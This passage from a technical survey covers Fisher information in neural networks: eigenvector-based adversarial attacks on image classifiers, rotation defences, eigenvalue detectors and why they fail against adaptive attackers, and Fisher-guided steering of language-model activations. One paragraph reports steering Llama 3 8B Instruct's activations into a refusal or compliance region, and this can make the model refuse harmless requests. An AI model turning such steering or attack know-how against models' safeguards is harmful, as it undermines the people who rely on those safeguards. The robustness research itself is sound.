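The leading eigenvector solves it, and the loss check described earlier determines its sign. If both signs raise the loss, the check keeps whichever one the computation returned. The otherwise identical attack in *Canonical foliations of neural networks* picks the sign that lowers the predicted class's probability more.

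Zhao and colleagues find the eigenvector by power iteration. On ImageNet, where each multiplication by G(x) sums over 1,000 classes, the computation took 48 seconds. They cut the time to 3 seconds by estimating the sum from about 200 labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities.

They then searched separately along the eigenvector and the loss gradient for the shortest step that changes each prediction. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and step lengths are Euclidean.

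| Dataset and network | Loss gradient: mean shortest step | Images fooled | Eigenvector: mean shortest step | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 94.98% | 1.80 | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10, shortened VGG | 1.11 | 95.21% | 1.06 | 97.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The step needed to fool the classifier was shorter along the leading eigenvector than along the gradient, by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Small steps in either direction can fool the classifier. If an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values, a step of length 0.47 changes each by about 0.0012 on average, a third of one brightness level out of 255. The eigenvector's advantage is clear only on MNIST, and the comparison did not include random directions or the second eigenvector.

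Zhao and colleagues also plotted the shortest step against log λmax for 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The step shrank roughly linearly as log λmax grew, which they take as evidence that eigenvalues measure local robustness. Differences in confidence alone would produce the same line. In a linear two-class model where every image has the same gradient length g, an image with logit difference s has margin s/g. For confident predictions, p₁p₂ is about e^(−s), so log λmax is about 2 log g − s. The margin therefore falls linearly with log λmax.

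The perturbations also transfer between networks. Zhao and colleagues used four networks on MNIST, two of them adversarially trained, and applied perturbations computed on one network to another. Perturbations from the ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 23% of the time on average, while those from the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 81% of the time. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry. Every network was fooled by all of its own perturbations at a nominal size of 2.0, although in the earlier test LeNet-5 needed a length of 2.1 to be fooled 90% of the time. The transfer rates may therefore count only images that fooled the source network.

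### When the eigenvector differs from the loss gradient

With two classes, the leading eigenvector and the loss gradient lie on the same line, so they can differ only when there are more classes. If a network has ten classes but two of them hold nearly all the probability, the other eight have weights close to zero in G(x). Unless their logit gradients are very large, G(x) is close to p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ, where s is the difference between the top two logits. The loss gradient for either of the top two classes is then also close to a multiple of ∇s, so the eigenvector attack perturbs the input along nearly the same line as the gradient attack but takes more computation.

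The leading eigenvector and the loss gradient point in different directions when several classes compete. In the earlier example with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one pixel drives the second logit, and another drives the third logit twice as strongly. The leading eigenvector is (−0.33, 0.94), the loss gradient for the first class points along (0.83, 0.55), and the angle between them is 76 degrees. For small steps of equal length, a step along the eigenvector produces 1.9 times the KL divergence of a step along the gradient but raises the loss only a quarter as fast. Moving along the gradient also reaches a class boundary sooner, at a distance of 0.83 instead of 0.95. The KL divergence also counts probability that moves between the two rival classes, which doesn't lower the probability of the predicted class.

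Perturbing along the leading eigenvector works better than following the loss gradient when rival classes lie in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier with a one-pixel input assigns probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and brightening the pixel raises the second logit and lowers the third, each at a rate of 1 per unit. The two effects cancel, so the loss gradient for the first class is exactly zero and gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. The single entry of G(x) is 0.6, and moving the pixel by 0.29 in either direction changes the label.

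If such cases were common, ImageNet should have shown the largest gap between the two attacks, but it showed the smallest. Label sampling may be part of the reason. When a network gives one class a probability of 0.999, all 200 sampled labels belong to that class 82% of the time. The estimated G(x) is then the outer product of one loss gradient with itself, and its leading eigenvector is that gradient.

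### Noise on the sensitive pixels of medical images

Sengupta and Anastasio use the eigenvectors to choose which pixels to disturb. They project an image onto enough of the leading eigenvectors of G(x) to cover a chosen share of the trace. The projection is the "task-sensitive" map, and the rest of the image is the "task-insensitive" map. They trained the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet18 from ten random initializations on each of three tasks.

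| Task | Classes | Image size | Test images | Precision, VGG16 / ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans: healthy, drusen (deposits under the retina) or abnormal new blood vessels | 3 | 256 × 256 | 300 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Chest X-rays: enlarged heart or not | 2 | 1024 × 1024 | 140 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Simulated brain MRI: faint added spot or not | 2 | 256 × 256 | 1,113 | 0.97 / 0.97 |

They replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels (about 650 to 2,000 in a 256 × 256 image) with Gaussian noise, choosing either the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive map or those with the smallest values in the insensitive map. They then divided the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) after adding noise to the insensitive pixels by the score after adding noise to the sensitive ones. A high ratio means that the map separates pixels that matter to the classifier from those that don't. They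 computed the same ratio for six standard methods of highlighting important image regions: DeepSHAP, EigenCAM, GradCAM, GradCAM++, ScoreCAM and xGradCAM. The Fisher map had the highest ratio for both networks on all three tasks.

The comparison omits the most natural baseline, the plain input gradient. With two classes, projecting onto the single eigenvector gives a multiple of ∇s, so for the X-rays and the MRI scans the Fisher map ranks pixels in the same order as the magnitude of the input gradient. On those tasks the result shows that gradients beat the six other methods on this test, and only the retinal scans could provide evidence specific to Fisher information.

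How the harmless pixels are chosen also favours the Fisher map. For the other six methods, both sets of pixels come from the same map. But the insensitive Fisher map is the image minus its projection onto one or two directions among tens of thousands, so it probably looks almost like the image. Its smallest values are then at the pixels closest to zero, which in many scans are dark background. Noise there may do little damage whatever the eigenvectors are.

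Replacing pixels with noise is also a large change, while the eigenvectors describe small ones. Sengupta and Anastasio claim only that their maps show local sensitivity, and say that showing causal or medical relevance would need other evidence, such as expert annotations. In their examples, VGG16's map for an enlarged heart was concentrated near the heart's borders and ResNet18's was more spread out, although the two networks were about equally accurate.

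In a further experiment, they changed every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss and recomputed the maps. For the retinal scans and X-rays, the correlation between the old and new sensitive maps was close to zero, lower than for any other method. They interpreted this as sensitivity to the attack. It also means that the leading direction at an image can give little information about the leading direction a short distance away.

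### Recomputing the direction

An attack can allow for this by taking several steps and finding a new direction before each. As long as the quadratic approximation holds, this resembles power iteration. The gradient of ½ηᵀG(x)η is G(x)η, so computing the gradient of the KL divergence at each step multiplies the current perturbation by G(x).

Roth and colleagues prove a version of this for the logit Jacobian J(x). An attack that maximises the size of the change in the logits is exactly power iteration on J(x)ᵀJ(x), which is G(x) without the softmax covariance, if it takes very large steps before rescaling and stays inside one linear region of a ReLU network. They also attacked a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten gradient steps per image. The resulting perturbations aligned strongly with the most sensitive input directions of the last hidden layer, and less and less with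 the weaker ones. They conclude that a single gradient is generally a poor approximation to the most sensitive direction.

Iterating also lets an attack follow the leading eigenvector as its direction changes. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel measure the benefit in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks Through Canonical Riemannian Foliations*, the published version of the paper on the two-step attack mentioned earlier. The attack moves 60% of the allowed length along the leading eigenvector at x and the rest along the leading eigenvector at the new point. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which the attack fools the classifier.

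| Total length | One step | Two steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.8% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| 0.6 | 80.9% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.0 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| 1.8 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

The second step adds at most about five percentage points. AutoAttack, whose components can run for 100 steps, adds about two more at intermediate lengths. For this network, perturbing the original image along its leading eigenvector therefore exposes most of the weaknesses that a strong attack finds. This may not hold for a network with saturated or masked gradients, where that eigenvector can be useless.

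A single step can fail to change the predicted class. Tron and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Near the centre of the input square, the sensitive direction turns quickly, and a straight step often crosses from one corner's region into the opposite corner's, which has the same label. Recomputing the direction halfway avoids this.

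Single steps have another use in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, which perturbs its training images along the leading eigenvector.

### Rotating the eigenvectors

In *An Information Geometric Perspective to Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Naddeo, Bouaynaya and Shterenberg (2022) call the one-step attack the Fisher spectral attack and propose a defence against it. They multiply every image by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes all the pixels but preserves lengths and angles, and train the network on the results. People cannot recognise the transformed images. If the new network computes the same function of the original image as the old one did, its Fisher matrix is QG(x)Qᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues as G(x) but rotated eigenvectors. An attacker who trains a substitute network on ordinary images will therefore probably perturb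 the input in the wrong direction.

This argument has a gap because the defended system also multiplies the attacked image by Q, so x + δ becomes Qx + Qδ and the perturbation rotates along with the eigenvectors. If the new network computed the same function, δ would fool it exactly as before. The defense can only help if the new network has learned a different function or the attacker adds the perturbation after the rotation.

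The function seems to be different, because accuracy on unattacked images fell from 98.2% to 94.5% on MNIST and from 93.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-10. Convolutional layers rely on neighbouring pixels being related, and the rotation destroys that structure. Naddeo and colleagues attribute the loss to settings tuned for ordinary images and expect a larger network to recover the lost accuracy.

Using perturbations with 0.3 times the norm of the image, they compared the defence with a method that trains a network to have smaller Fisher eigenvalues. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy.

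| Dataset | Attack | Rotated images | Smaller eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | sign of the loss gradient | 15% | 34% |
| MNIST | leading eigenvector | 28% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | sign of the loss gradient | 25% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | leading eigenvector | 24% | 38% |

The drop is relative, so it doesn't show that the rotated network started with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the rotated network still classifies about 58% of all images correctly after the eigenvector attack, the same as a network that started at the ordinary 93.3% and lost 38% of that accuracy. The rotation keeps its advantage in the other three rows under the same assumption.

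The defence depends on keeping Q secret, and Naddeo and colleagues compare Q to an encryption key. The rotation does not shrink the eigenvalues, so it gives no reason to expect protection against someone who knows Q.

### Detecting attacked images

Zhao and colleagues also use the eigenvalues to detect attacked images. Like the scores of Martin and Elster, the eigenvalues tend to be larger for attacked images. On MNIST, the values of λmax for ordinary and attacked images overlapped, so they gave the 20 largest eigenvalues to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. With ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues can be nonzero, so at least eleven of the forest's 20 inputs contain only numerical error.

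They trained the detector on ordinary, noisy and attacked images. The table compares its AUC with that of an earlier detector that combines a score for how typical an image's features are with one for the network's uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST: earlier detector | MNIST: eigenvalues | CIFAR-10: earlier detector | CIFAR-10: eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.824 | 0.961 | 0.764 | 0.802 |
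| One step towards a random class | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| Optimised perturbation | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.938 | 0.995 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Leading eigenvector | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.980 |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. On MNIST, a detector trained on one kind of attack still reached an AUC between 0.89 and 0.99 on the other kinds.

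None of these attacks took the detector into account, and similar detectors have fared badly against attacks that do. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detection methods they examined. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors, including the kind they used for comparison, can fail this way. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked four newer methods, one of which, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, also relies on a measure of sensitivity. In every case the protected classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector's AUC fell below 0.5, worse than guessing. Neither paper tested the eigenvalue detector, so its AUC figures apply only to attackers who ignore it.

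*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason for doubt. Suppose that, for every perturbation up to length ε, a detector either rejects the perturbed image or lets the classifier label it correctly. One can then build a classifier that resists every perturbation up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the unperturbed original is within that distance. The image it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label is correct.

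The search is far too slow for practical use, but the construction can be used to check claims about detectors. Robust classifiers are hard to build, so a detection result that implies an extremely robust one is probably wrong. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later evaluations completely broke many of the 14.

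## Which hidden feature directions change predictions

Between the pixels and the logits, a classifier computes a series of activation vectors. Directions in these vectors often correspond to something recognisable, such as a texture in an image network or the language of a text in a language model. The Fisher matrix can rank them by their effect on the output. Let h be the activation vector at layer ℓ, and let J_ℓ be the matrix of derivatives of the C logits with respect to h. The hidden-layer Fisher matrix is

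G_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ Q(p) J_ℓ,

and a small change v to the activations produces a KL divergence of about ½vᵀG_ℓv. At the input this matrix is G(x), and at the logits it is Q(p).

### From layer to layer

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, work out how the matrices of neighbouring layers are related. If A_ℓ contains the derivatives of layer ℓ+1's activations with respect to layer ℓ's, the chain rule gives

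G_ℓ = A_ℓᵀ G_{ℓ+1} A_ℓ.

If G_{ℓ+1} is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and the layer between ℓ and ℓ+1 doubles the first activation and halves the second, then G_ℓ is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. The first direction is eight times as sensitive as the second before the layer, but half as sensitive after it.

Small distortions can compound over many layers. In a network with residual connections, each layer adds its output to its input, so A_ℓ is the identity matrix plus a correction. Wang and colleagues show that if no correction stretches a vector by more than a factor ρ < 1, each layer multiplies the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by at most ((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))². For ρ = 0.1 and 12 layers, the ratio grows by a factor of at most about 120. The actual growth can be much smaller, because one layer may undo the distortion of another.

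The rank of G_ℓ cannot increase from one layer to the layer before it. If a layer turns a perturbation into a change that doesn't affect the output, the perturbation doesn't affect the output either. A narrow layer therefore limits the rank of G_ℓ at every earlier layer, even when there are many classes.

In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) study a network that estimates an object's horizontal position from very noisy camera images. The Fisher information in a layer's activations limits how precisely anyone could estimate the position from them. In a network without skip connections, this information cannot increase from one layer to the next, which resembles the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information to it. They found that the network learned to pass on nearly all of this information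 during training, but lost some of it again when trained for too long.

The eigenvalues of G_ℓ can rise or fall with depth, as in the two-direction example. The inequality does not imply that they shrink, because Weimar and colleagues vary one property of the image and measure its effect at different layers, whereas G_ℓ measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the output. If v is the change at layer ℓ caused by a single change to the image, the recursion gives the same value of vᵀG_ℓv at every layer.

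### Image distortions that people notice

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used a related matrix to compare networks with human vision. They perturbed the pixels and measured the effect at a hidden layer, treating the layer's activations as the mean of a response with Gaussian noise. The Fisher matrix is then JᵀJ, where J holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. It doesn't contain Q(p), because this response model has no class probabilities.

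The first and last eigenvectors of a layer's Fisher information matrix with respect to the input are the distortions that should be easiest and hardest to see if human vision worked like that layer. People's detection threshold for a distortion should then be proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If the first and last eigenvalues are 100 and 1, people should need ten times as much of the last distortion as of the first to detect it.

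Berardino and colleagues computed these two distortions for six photographs. In each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. From 120 trials per distortion, the researchers estimated the threshold, which is the distortion strength at which the person was right 75% of the time. A good model of human vision should give a large ratio between the threshold for the distortion it predicts is hardest to see and the threshold for the one it predicts is easiest to see.

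Berardino and colleagues first tested six layers of VGG16 on ten people, and the early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deep ones. People easily saw the distortions to which the deep layers were most sensitive, but in general they also easily saw those to which the deep layers were least sensitive. Berardino and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to disregard too much, or that its architecture may force it to. The sixth layer has fewer activations than the image has pixels, so some distortions must have no first-order effect there.

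The second experiment, with 19 people, compared three models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted images. The first was an ordinary four-layer convolutional network, the second reweighted the layers of VGG16, and the third imitated an early stage of the visual system, including how neurons adjust to local brightness and contrast.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with ratings of unseen images | Ratio of human thresholds |
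|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 436,908 | 0.86 | lower than for early VGG16 layers |
| Reweighted VGG16 | 13 | 0.84 | lower than for early VGG16 layers |
| Early visual system | 12 | 0.82 | higher than for any VGG16 layer |

The eigenvectors clearly separated the three models, which the ordinary test on held-out ratings had barely told apart. But the eigenvector test uses only two directions per image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it cannot distinguish models that share these two directions but differ in others.

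### Changes that leave the output alone

Adversarial perturbations alter a network's prediction even though people can barely see them. Excessive invariance is the opposite fault, in which a large visible change leaves the prediction the same. The low rank of G(x) makes such changes easy to construct. Suppose a ten-class classifier of 784-pixel digit images has linear logits, and we want to turn a 3 into an 8 without changing the classifier's output. We take the difference between the two images, remove the part that lies along the nine or fewer sensitive directions, and add the rest to the 3. The class probabilities stay exactly the same. If the difference had a random direction, the removed part would contain on average at most 9/784 of its squared length, and the remaining change would typically be more than 99% as long as the full difference. The removed part would be larger for real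 digits, because a trained network is sensitive to some of the differences between them.

In a nonlinear network, one has to recompute the output-preserving directions after each step. To make the noisy but confidently classified images mentioned earlier, Grementieri and Fioresi projected a random direction onto them, took a small step along the result, and repeated the projection at each new image.

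Their paths along the sensitive directions connected every pair of test digits they tried, and some reached mirrored digits that look like letters. But when they started from a noisy image, 10,000 steps towards a clean digit still produced a noisy version of it. They conclude that all real digits lie on a single surface, or "leaf", of at most nine dimensions, and that noisy images lie on other leaves. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because steps of length 0.1 can drift off such a surface when the sensitive directions change abruptly between linear regions. They also used a partly trained network, since further training shrinks G(x) until its rank is hard to measure.

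Whether the sensitive directions fit together into surfaces, called leaves, depends on the activation function. Grementieri and Fioresi prove that leaves exist locally for ReLU networks where the rank is constant, and Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, show that the exceptional points have zero volume. Moving along one sensitive direction, then another, then back along each in turn can leave a gap. If the sensitive directions cannot close that gap, they do not fit together into a surface. Tron and Fioresi used this test to compare activation functions on an MNIST network with nine sensitive directions. The directions and gaps together spanned 9 dimensions for ReLU, an average of 44.8 for GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 45 for the sigmoid. The maximum is 45 because nine directions form 36 pairs, each of which can add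 one dimension.

This failure affects only the sensitive directions. In a smooth network, the inputs that share one set of probabilities still form a surface wherever the rank is constant, so *Canonical foliations of neural networks* can describe movements along this surface that leave the output unchanged. Excessive invariance therefore does not depend on ReLU.

### The matrix in language models

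GPT-2 Small, a language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but activation vectors of only 768 numbers, so the limit of C − 1 doesn't restrict the rank of G_ℓ, and all 768 eigenvalues can be nonzero. Wang and colleagues computed the full spectrum at four layers, using 100 pieces of text for each. They summarise it by an effective rank, which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

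| Layer of GPT-2 Small | Median effective rank | Share of the 768 directions | Largest eigenvalue over smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 95 million |
| 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 71 million |
| 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 50 million |
| 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 49 million |

A few directions dominate at every layer, most strongly in the early layers. The ratio in the last column only doubles from layer 11 to layer 3, so most of the imbalance is already present near the output.

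Wang and colleagues report effective ranks of 3 to 6 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which each have 4,096 activations. They estimated only the 50 largest eigenvalues and used only about 1,000 of the most probable tokens. Leaving out the smaller eigenvalues lowers the effective rank, so these figures are not comparable with those for GPT-2 Small.

Only a few directions have large Fisher eigenvalues, largely because the model usually gives only a few next tokens high probability. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, predicts the spectrum at the last layer without computing any eigenvalues. Picozzi standardises the coordinates, multiplies each token's probability by the squared distance of its unembedding vector from the average one, and sorts the results. For nine models from five families, the sorted list matched eigenvalues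 8 to 32 to within a typical factor of 1.15 to 1.23.

Picozzi also checked that G_ℓ predicts real changes in the next-token distribution by slightly perturbing the activations of 11 models at a quarter, half and three quarters of their depth. In 99 comparisons, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the true KL divergence can be larger or smaller than the quadratic estimate.

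Removing a feature is a larger change than these nudges. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Picozzi set one active feature to zero in each of 303 tests on Pythia-410M. The quadratic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the resulting KL divergences. The strength of the feature's activation alone gave 0.896, so the size of the change accounted for most of the ranking and its direction for the rest.

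### Variance and sensitivity

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another common way to look for important directions. It finds those along which activations vary most across the data, but says nothing about the effect of these variations on the output. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, that vary independently with variances 100 and 1. The classifier has two classes, and the difference between their logits is s = 0.1h₁ + 2h₂. PCA ranks h₁ first because it accounts for 99% of the variance. At a point where both classes have probability 0.5, the two directions have these effects:

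| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the data | 100 | 1 |
| KL divergence for a step of length 0.1 | 0.0000125 | 0.005 |
| KL divergence for a step of one standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Share of the variance of s | 20% | 80% |

A step along h₂ has 400 times the effect of an equally long step along h₁, and about 3.6 times the effect when both steps are the size that occurs in the data. The leading eigenvector of G_ℓ is almost exactly h₂. The step (2, −0.1) doesn't change the output, although it lies almost entirely along the direction with the most variance.

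The gap between 400 and 3.6 arises because activations, unlike pixels, have no natural unit. Dividing h₁ by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every prediction the same, but h₁ now has variance 1 and moves s by 1 per unit. Picozzi stresses this freedom, which covers any invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates. The principal components and the eigenvectors of G_ℓ depend on the choice of coordinates. The KL divergence caused by a given change in the activations does not, and neither do the eigenvalues of G_ℓΣ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the only nonzero eigenvalue of G_ℓΣ is 1.25, which is p₁p₂ times the variance of s.

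In GPT-2 Small, high-variance directions in the activations before layer 6 tend to be more sensitive, unlike h₁ in the example. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed these activations for about two million tokens and measured the KL divergence of the next-token distribution. Random directions with the same covariance as real activations, which lean towards the high-variance directions, changed the output more than completely random ones. This implies higher sensitivity along high-variance directions because, for small steps, the expected KL divergence for a completely random direction is proportional to the average eigenvalue of G_ℓ, while for a covariance-matched one it is proportional to an average of sensitivities weighted by variance.

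SAE features changed the output more than completely random directions, but only some changed it more than covariance-matched random directions. Features from SAEs that use fewer directions per activation had larger effects. Lee and Heimersheim were surprised that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did not find more influential directions than ordinary SAEs. They suspect that the output-preserving SAEs spread their features more evenly over all directions, including those with little variance. The comparison included neither the leading principal components nor the leading eigenvectors of G_ℓ, so it doesn't show how much the two overlap.

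Many earlier experiments moved an activation towards another one, which also subtracts part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim also found that these directions changed the output more than differences between two unrelated activations did. Once the researchers removed the effect of this subtraction, differences between real activations changed the output only slightly more than covariance-matched random directions.

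### Steering along insensitive directions

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. An attacker looks for directions with large eigenvalues, whereas steering usually aims to change one aspect of the output and leave the rest alone. Let q be the gradient of a concept score, such as the preference for "runs" over "run", with respect to the activations. Of all the activation changes that raise the score by a set amount, the one with the smallest KL divergence is proportional to G_ℓ⁻¹q, with the pseudoinverse replacing the inverse if some eigenvalues are zero.

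For the matrix from the start of this section, with 4 and 0.5 on the diagonal, and q = (1, 1), a step of (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.56. The Fisher step, (0.11, 0.89), raises the score by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.22, because most of it lies along the direction to which predictions are less sensitive.

Wang and colleagues tested this by steering models until one of three verb endings reached a chosen probability, from 0.3 to 0.9, and measuring the KL divergence among all unrelated tokens. Steering along q alone disturbed these tokens more than the Fisher steps did, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. In the deepest layer tested, the difference was no longer significant. The matrix is less lopsided there, so correcting for its shape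 helps less.

Picozzi reports much larger gains. Over paths of many small steps, Fisher steering accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL divergence than steering along the plain gradient. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Picozzi sums the divergence between successive outputs over the whole vocabulary and uses other tasks. For single steps, Picozzi predicted the advantage of Fisher steering from G_ℓ before each intervention. This local estimate was less accurate for larger steps, as the measured advantage was 92% of the prediction for the smallest of three step sizes and 76% for the largest.

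### Plateaus and barriers

For still larger changes, the local matrix can miss the most important effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, proposed that real activations sit on plateaus, where small perturbations hardly change the output. A flat start alone doesn't show this, because KL divergence initially grows with the square of the step size and so starts flat for any smooth network. A better test compares real activations with artificial ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and found no such plateaus around them.

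Training creates the plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that, along straight lines between activations after the first layer, the output hardly changed within large regions and changed sharply between them. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. The regions are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. A path between two prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates inside the network switched sign.

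Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the boundaries in more detail by rotating one activation towards another and measuring how fast the activations a few layers later changed. This speed is related to the Fisher quantity without Q(p), measured at a hidden layer. It was low near each real activation and high between two of them, forming a barrier. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of at least 0.94 in every model tested. G_ℓ computed at a real activation describes the low-speed region on one side of the barrier, much as the first slope in the earlier curvature example described only the first 0.05 units of distance.

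Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a Fisher matrix could produce the shape of a plateau's edge. They rotated activations at layer 2 along each of two directions and along mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the activations near the output had changed by a set amount. If a matrix determines the response, these angles trace an ellipse, and a mixture needs the same angle as a pure direction once each axis has been rescaled. They fitted a more general curve with an exponent p, which is 2 for an ellipse and larger if pure directions have more effect than mixtures.

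| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Differences between prompts with and without a concept | 2.42 |
| SAE features | 2.28 |
| Directions found by searching for large downstream effects | 2.21 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The result for concept directions also held in five other language models and when the researchers measured KL divergence instead of activations. The effect is small. With p = 2.3, the median for concept directions, an equal mixture of two directions has to be pushed about 5% further than either alone. Still, a quadratic form cannot produce this effect for thousands of features in a space with fewer dimensions. If all eigenvalues are equal, no direction stands out, and if they differ, mixtures of the most sensitive directions have more effect than the least sensitive features do. For small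 enough nudges, G_ℓ determines the KL divergence and p has to be 2, so a larger p reflects behaviour near the edge of the plateau.

The method rescales each direction by its own sensitivity, so a value of 2 does not mean that principal components are insensitive. Before rescaling, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones, measured by KL divergence.

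The barriers can also help in choosing how far to steer. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region where the model refuses a request and another where it complies. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. When steering from English to Chinese, they set the strength separately for each activation so that it ended inside the Chinese region. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens.

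## Training networks to have smaller leading eigenvalues

Multiplying a network's logits by 5 can shrink λmax of G(x) without moving any class boundary, so a small leading eigenvalue does not by itself make a network robust. It could still be a good training goal if networks usually reach it by becoming less sensitive to their inputs. Four groups have trained image classifiers with methods derived from the input Fisher matrix, and all report better resistance to adversarial perturbations. Two of them also train on perturbed images, which makes networks more robust regardless of how the eigenvalues change.

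### Penalising the eigenvalue

The obvious loss is the cross-entropy plus μ times λmax of G(x), where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent can lower this loss by scaling up the logits, which leaves the margin unchanged. In the earlier two-class example, multiplying the logits by 5 cuts the cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.00005 and also lowers λmax.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, start from this loss but train with a different one. They considered G(x) too large to handle, although the C × C shortcut described earlier avoids that problem. In its place they use the Fisher matrix for nudges to the probabilities themselves, whose trace is Σ_i 1/p_i. Their loss is

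cross-entropy + μ Σ_i 1/p_i.

This step drops the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the pixels. These derivatives shrink as the network becomes confident. With two classes, Σ 1/p_i equals 1/(p₁p₂), and λmax of G(x) is p₁p₂‖∇s‖². For a given logit gradient, the penalty is therefore largest where λmax is smallest.

The penalty makes the network less confident. With ten classes and μ = 0.02, one of the values Shen and colleagues used on MNIST, the loss for an image is lowest when the correct class has probability 0.31 and each of the others 0.08. They compare the effect to label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels. Lower confidence need not reduce λmax. When the correct class has probability 0.99, its logit leads the others by 4.8 times as much as when it has probability 0.31. If the logit gradients shrink in proportion to this lead, their squares fall by a factor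 of 23 as the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.31. The leading eigenvalue of Q(p) rises by a factor of 22, so λmax hardly changes.

With a slightly larger μ, accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits stayed at 98.8%, and one step of length 6 along the leading eigenvector fooled the network on fewer than 10% of images. But other one-step attacks of the same length fooled it on more than 60% with μ = 0.02. Zhao and colleagues had found the eigenvector about as effective as the loss gradient on undefended networks. The penalty seems mainly to have made the eigenvector a less effective attack direction, though it may also have moved the class boundaries somewhat, since nine standard attacks needed perturbations 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as before. Shen and colleagues do not report λmax of G(x) before and after training.

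### Setting a target for the eigenvalues

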